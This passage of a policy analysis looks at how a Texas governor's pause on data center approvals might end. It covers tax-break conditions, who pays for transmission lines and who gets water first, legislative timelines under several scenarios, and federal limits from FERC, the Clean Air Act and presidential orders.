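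Lawmakers could also keep the exemption and attach conditions. At the July hearing they discussed making companies report their electricity and water use in return for the tax break, according to Government Technology's *Texas Senators Examine Rising Cost of Data Center Tax Breaks*. The committee took no vote. Abbott wanted annual reports from all new data centers, and Hinojosa wants what she calls full transparency, so both parties could accept a reporting requirement. The requirement would work better as a separate law, because a company that lost its tax break under SB 293 would no longer have to meet the conditions attached to it.

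Both parties also say data centers should pay for the power lines built to serve them, but it is hard to define which lines those are. A short line from a substation to a data center campus plainly serves one customer, while a long 765-kilovolt line also helps everyone else on the grid. Texas Policy Research wants any new rules to apply to every large electricity user, including factories, not just data centers. Some Republican senators may prefer that, and Hinojosa could probably accept it if households got the same protection.

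On water, Abbott proposed closed-loop cooling, while Hinojosa would put residents ahead of data centers when supplies run short. The two ideas are compatible, but hers would need more votes from senators who dislike interfering with contracts. The rest of her list offers less common ground. Senator Bettencourt opposes local control, and a requirement for union labor has little chance in a Republican Senate. If Hinojosa insists on all six proposals, the pause could last much longer than if she settled for the tax repeal, power costs and public reporting.

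### How long a pause could last

The regular session opens on January 12, 2027, and the constitution limits it to 140 days, so it must end by May 31. For the first 60 days, a chamber generally cannot pass ordinary bills unless four-fifths of its members vote to change the order of business. Emergency matters that the governor submits in a special message are exempt. Hinojosa could declare data centers an emergency item as soon as she takes office on January 19, which would allow early votes but not require them.

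New laws take effect 90 days after the session ends unless two-thirds of all members of each chamber, 21 senators and 100 representatives, vote for an earlier date. For a session ending May 31, that is the end of August, and lawmakers usually write September 1 into their bills. Huffman's 23 supporters would be enough in the Senate if they all kept supporting the bill, but some may support repeal without wanting it to take effect immediately. If Democrats hold a bare majority of 76 House seats, they would need 24 Republicans.

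The cases below assume that Hinojosa orders a stop on January 19 and that no court ends it first.

| Case | When the pause would end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers pass a narrow bill as an emergency item, with two-thirds in each chamber | Mid-March 2027 | About 2 months |
| A law passes near the end of the session, and Hinojosa lifts the pause when she signs it | By June 20, 2027 | About 5 months |
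| Hinojosa waits for that law to take effect | September 1, 2027 | About 7½ months |
| She waits for agencies to write the detailed rules | Late 2028 | Almost 2 years |
| No law passes until the 2029 session | September 1, 2029 | More than 2½ years |

Ending the pause within two months is possible but ambitious. The House will have a new majority and a new speaker, who must appoint committees before they can hold hearings. A bill passed that quickly would probably do little beyond ending the tax exemption, so it might not protect Granbury residents from noise. Five months is more likely if Hinojosa keeps to her October wording, under which the pause ends when the Legislature passes laws, even if they have not yet taken effect.

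The fourth case is fairly plausible. Senate Bill 6 gave the PUC about 18 months to revise transmission charges, and a similar timetable for a 2027 law would run to the end of 2028. If Hinojosa lifted her pause before the new rules were finished, developers could rush to get approvals under the old ones. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the new law to any project approved after a certain date, even if the agencies finished the rules later.

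If no law passes by May 31, Hinojosa would have to choose between calling special sessions, accepting a weaker deal and continuing the pause indefinitely. The Legislature's next regular session starts on January 9, 2029. By then courts would probably have ruled on the pause, and a two-year halt would be hard to call temporary. Republican senators who want the pause to end would have some reason to pass a bill, but those who expect a court to end it could wait.

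Mesa cited a forecast by TD Cowen, an investment firm, that Abbott's push to issue permits before he leaves office will probably make Democrats press Hinojosa to take a firm stand, and that an early deal with developers is now less likely. A five-month pause might add little to the delay that large grid-dependent projects already face in Batch Zero, but it could account for the entire delay for a project waiting on an air permit.

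### Federal limits

President Trump responded to Hinojosa's win by saying he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index. That sounds more like a plan to encourage building elsewhere than a threat to overrule Texas. It may be more effective, because the president has few direct ways to make a state issue a data center a permit or connect it to the grid.

ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas and has only limited links to the rest of the country, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has much less authority there than elsewhere. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to take charge of connecting large customers to interstate transmission lines. Such rules could help a developer in El Paso or the Panhandle but would not ordinarily cover a campus in Oncor's area. The Energy Department can order temporary connections in an electricity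 emergency, even in ERCOT, but that power is meant to maintain supply during a shortage, which adding a 500 MW customer would worsen.

Federal law limits a pause on air permits more tightly. TCEQ issues permits for the largest gas plants under the federal Clean Air Act, which requires a decision within a year of a complete application. A five-month pause could fit within that limit for a recent application but might not for one pending since the spring of 2026. If TCEQ stopped processing these permits, the Environmental Protection Agency could eventually take over the program. That would probably take longer than the pause, so a lawsuit by the developer is the more immediate risk.

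Congress could override state moratoriums, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and no such bill appears close to passing. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump asked for a federal law to override many state rules on AI, but he told the drafters not to target otherwise lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. His August 26, 2026 order restricting purchases of some foreign-made equipment for the power grid could slow construction, and WilmerHale warned that it could force data center developers to find other suppliers.
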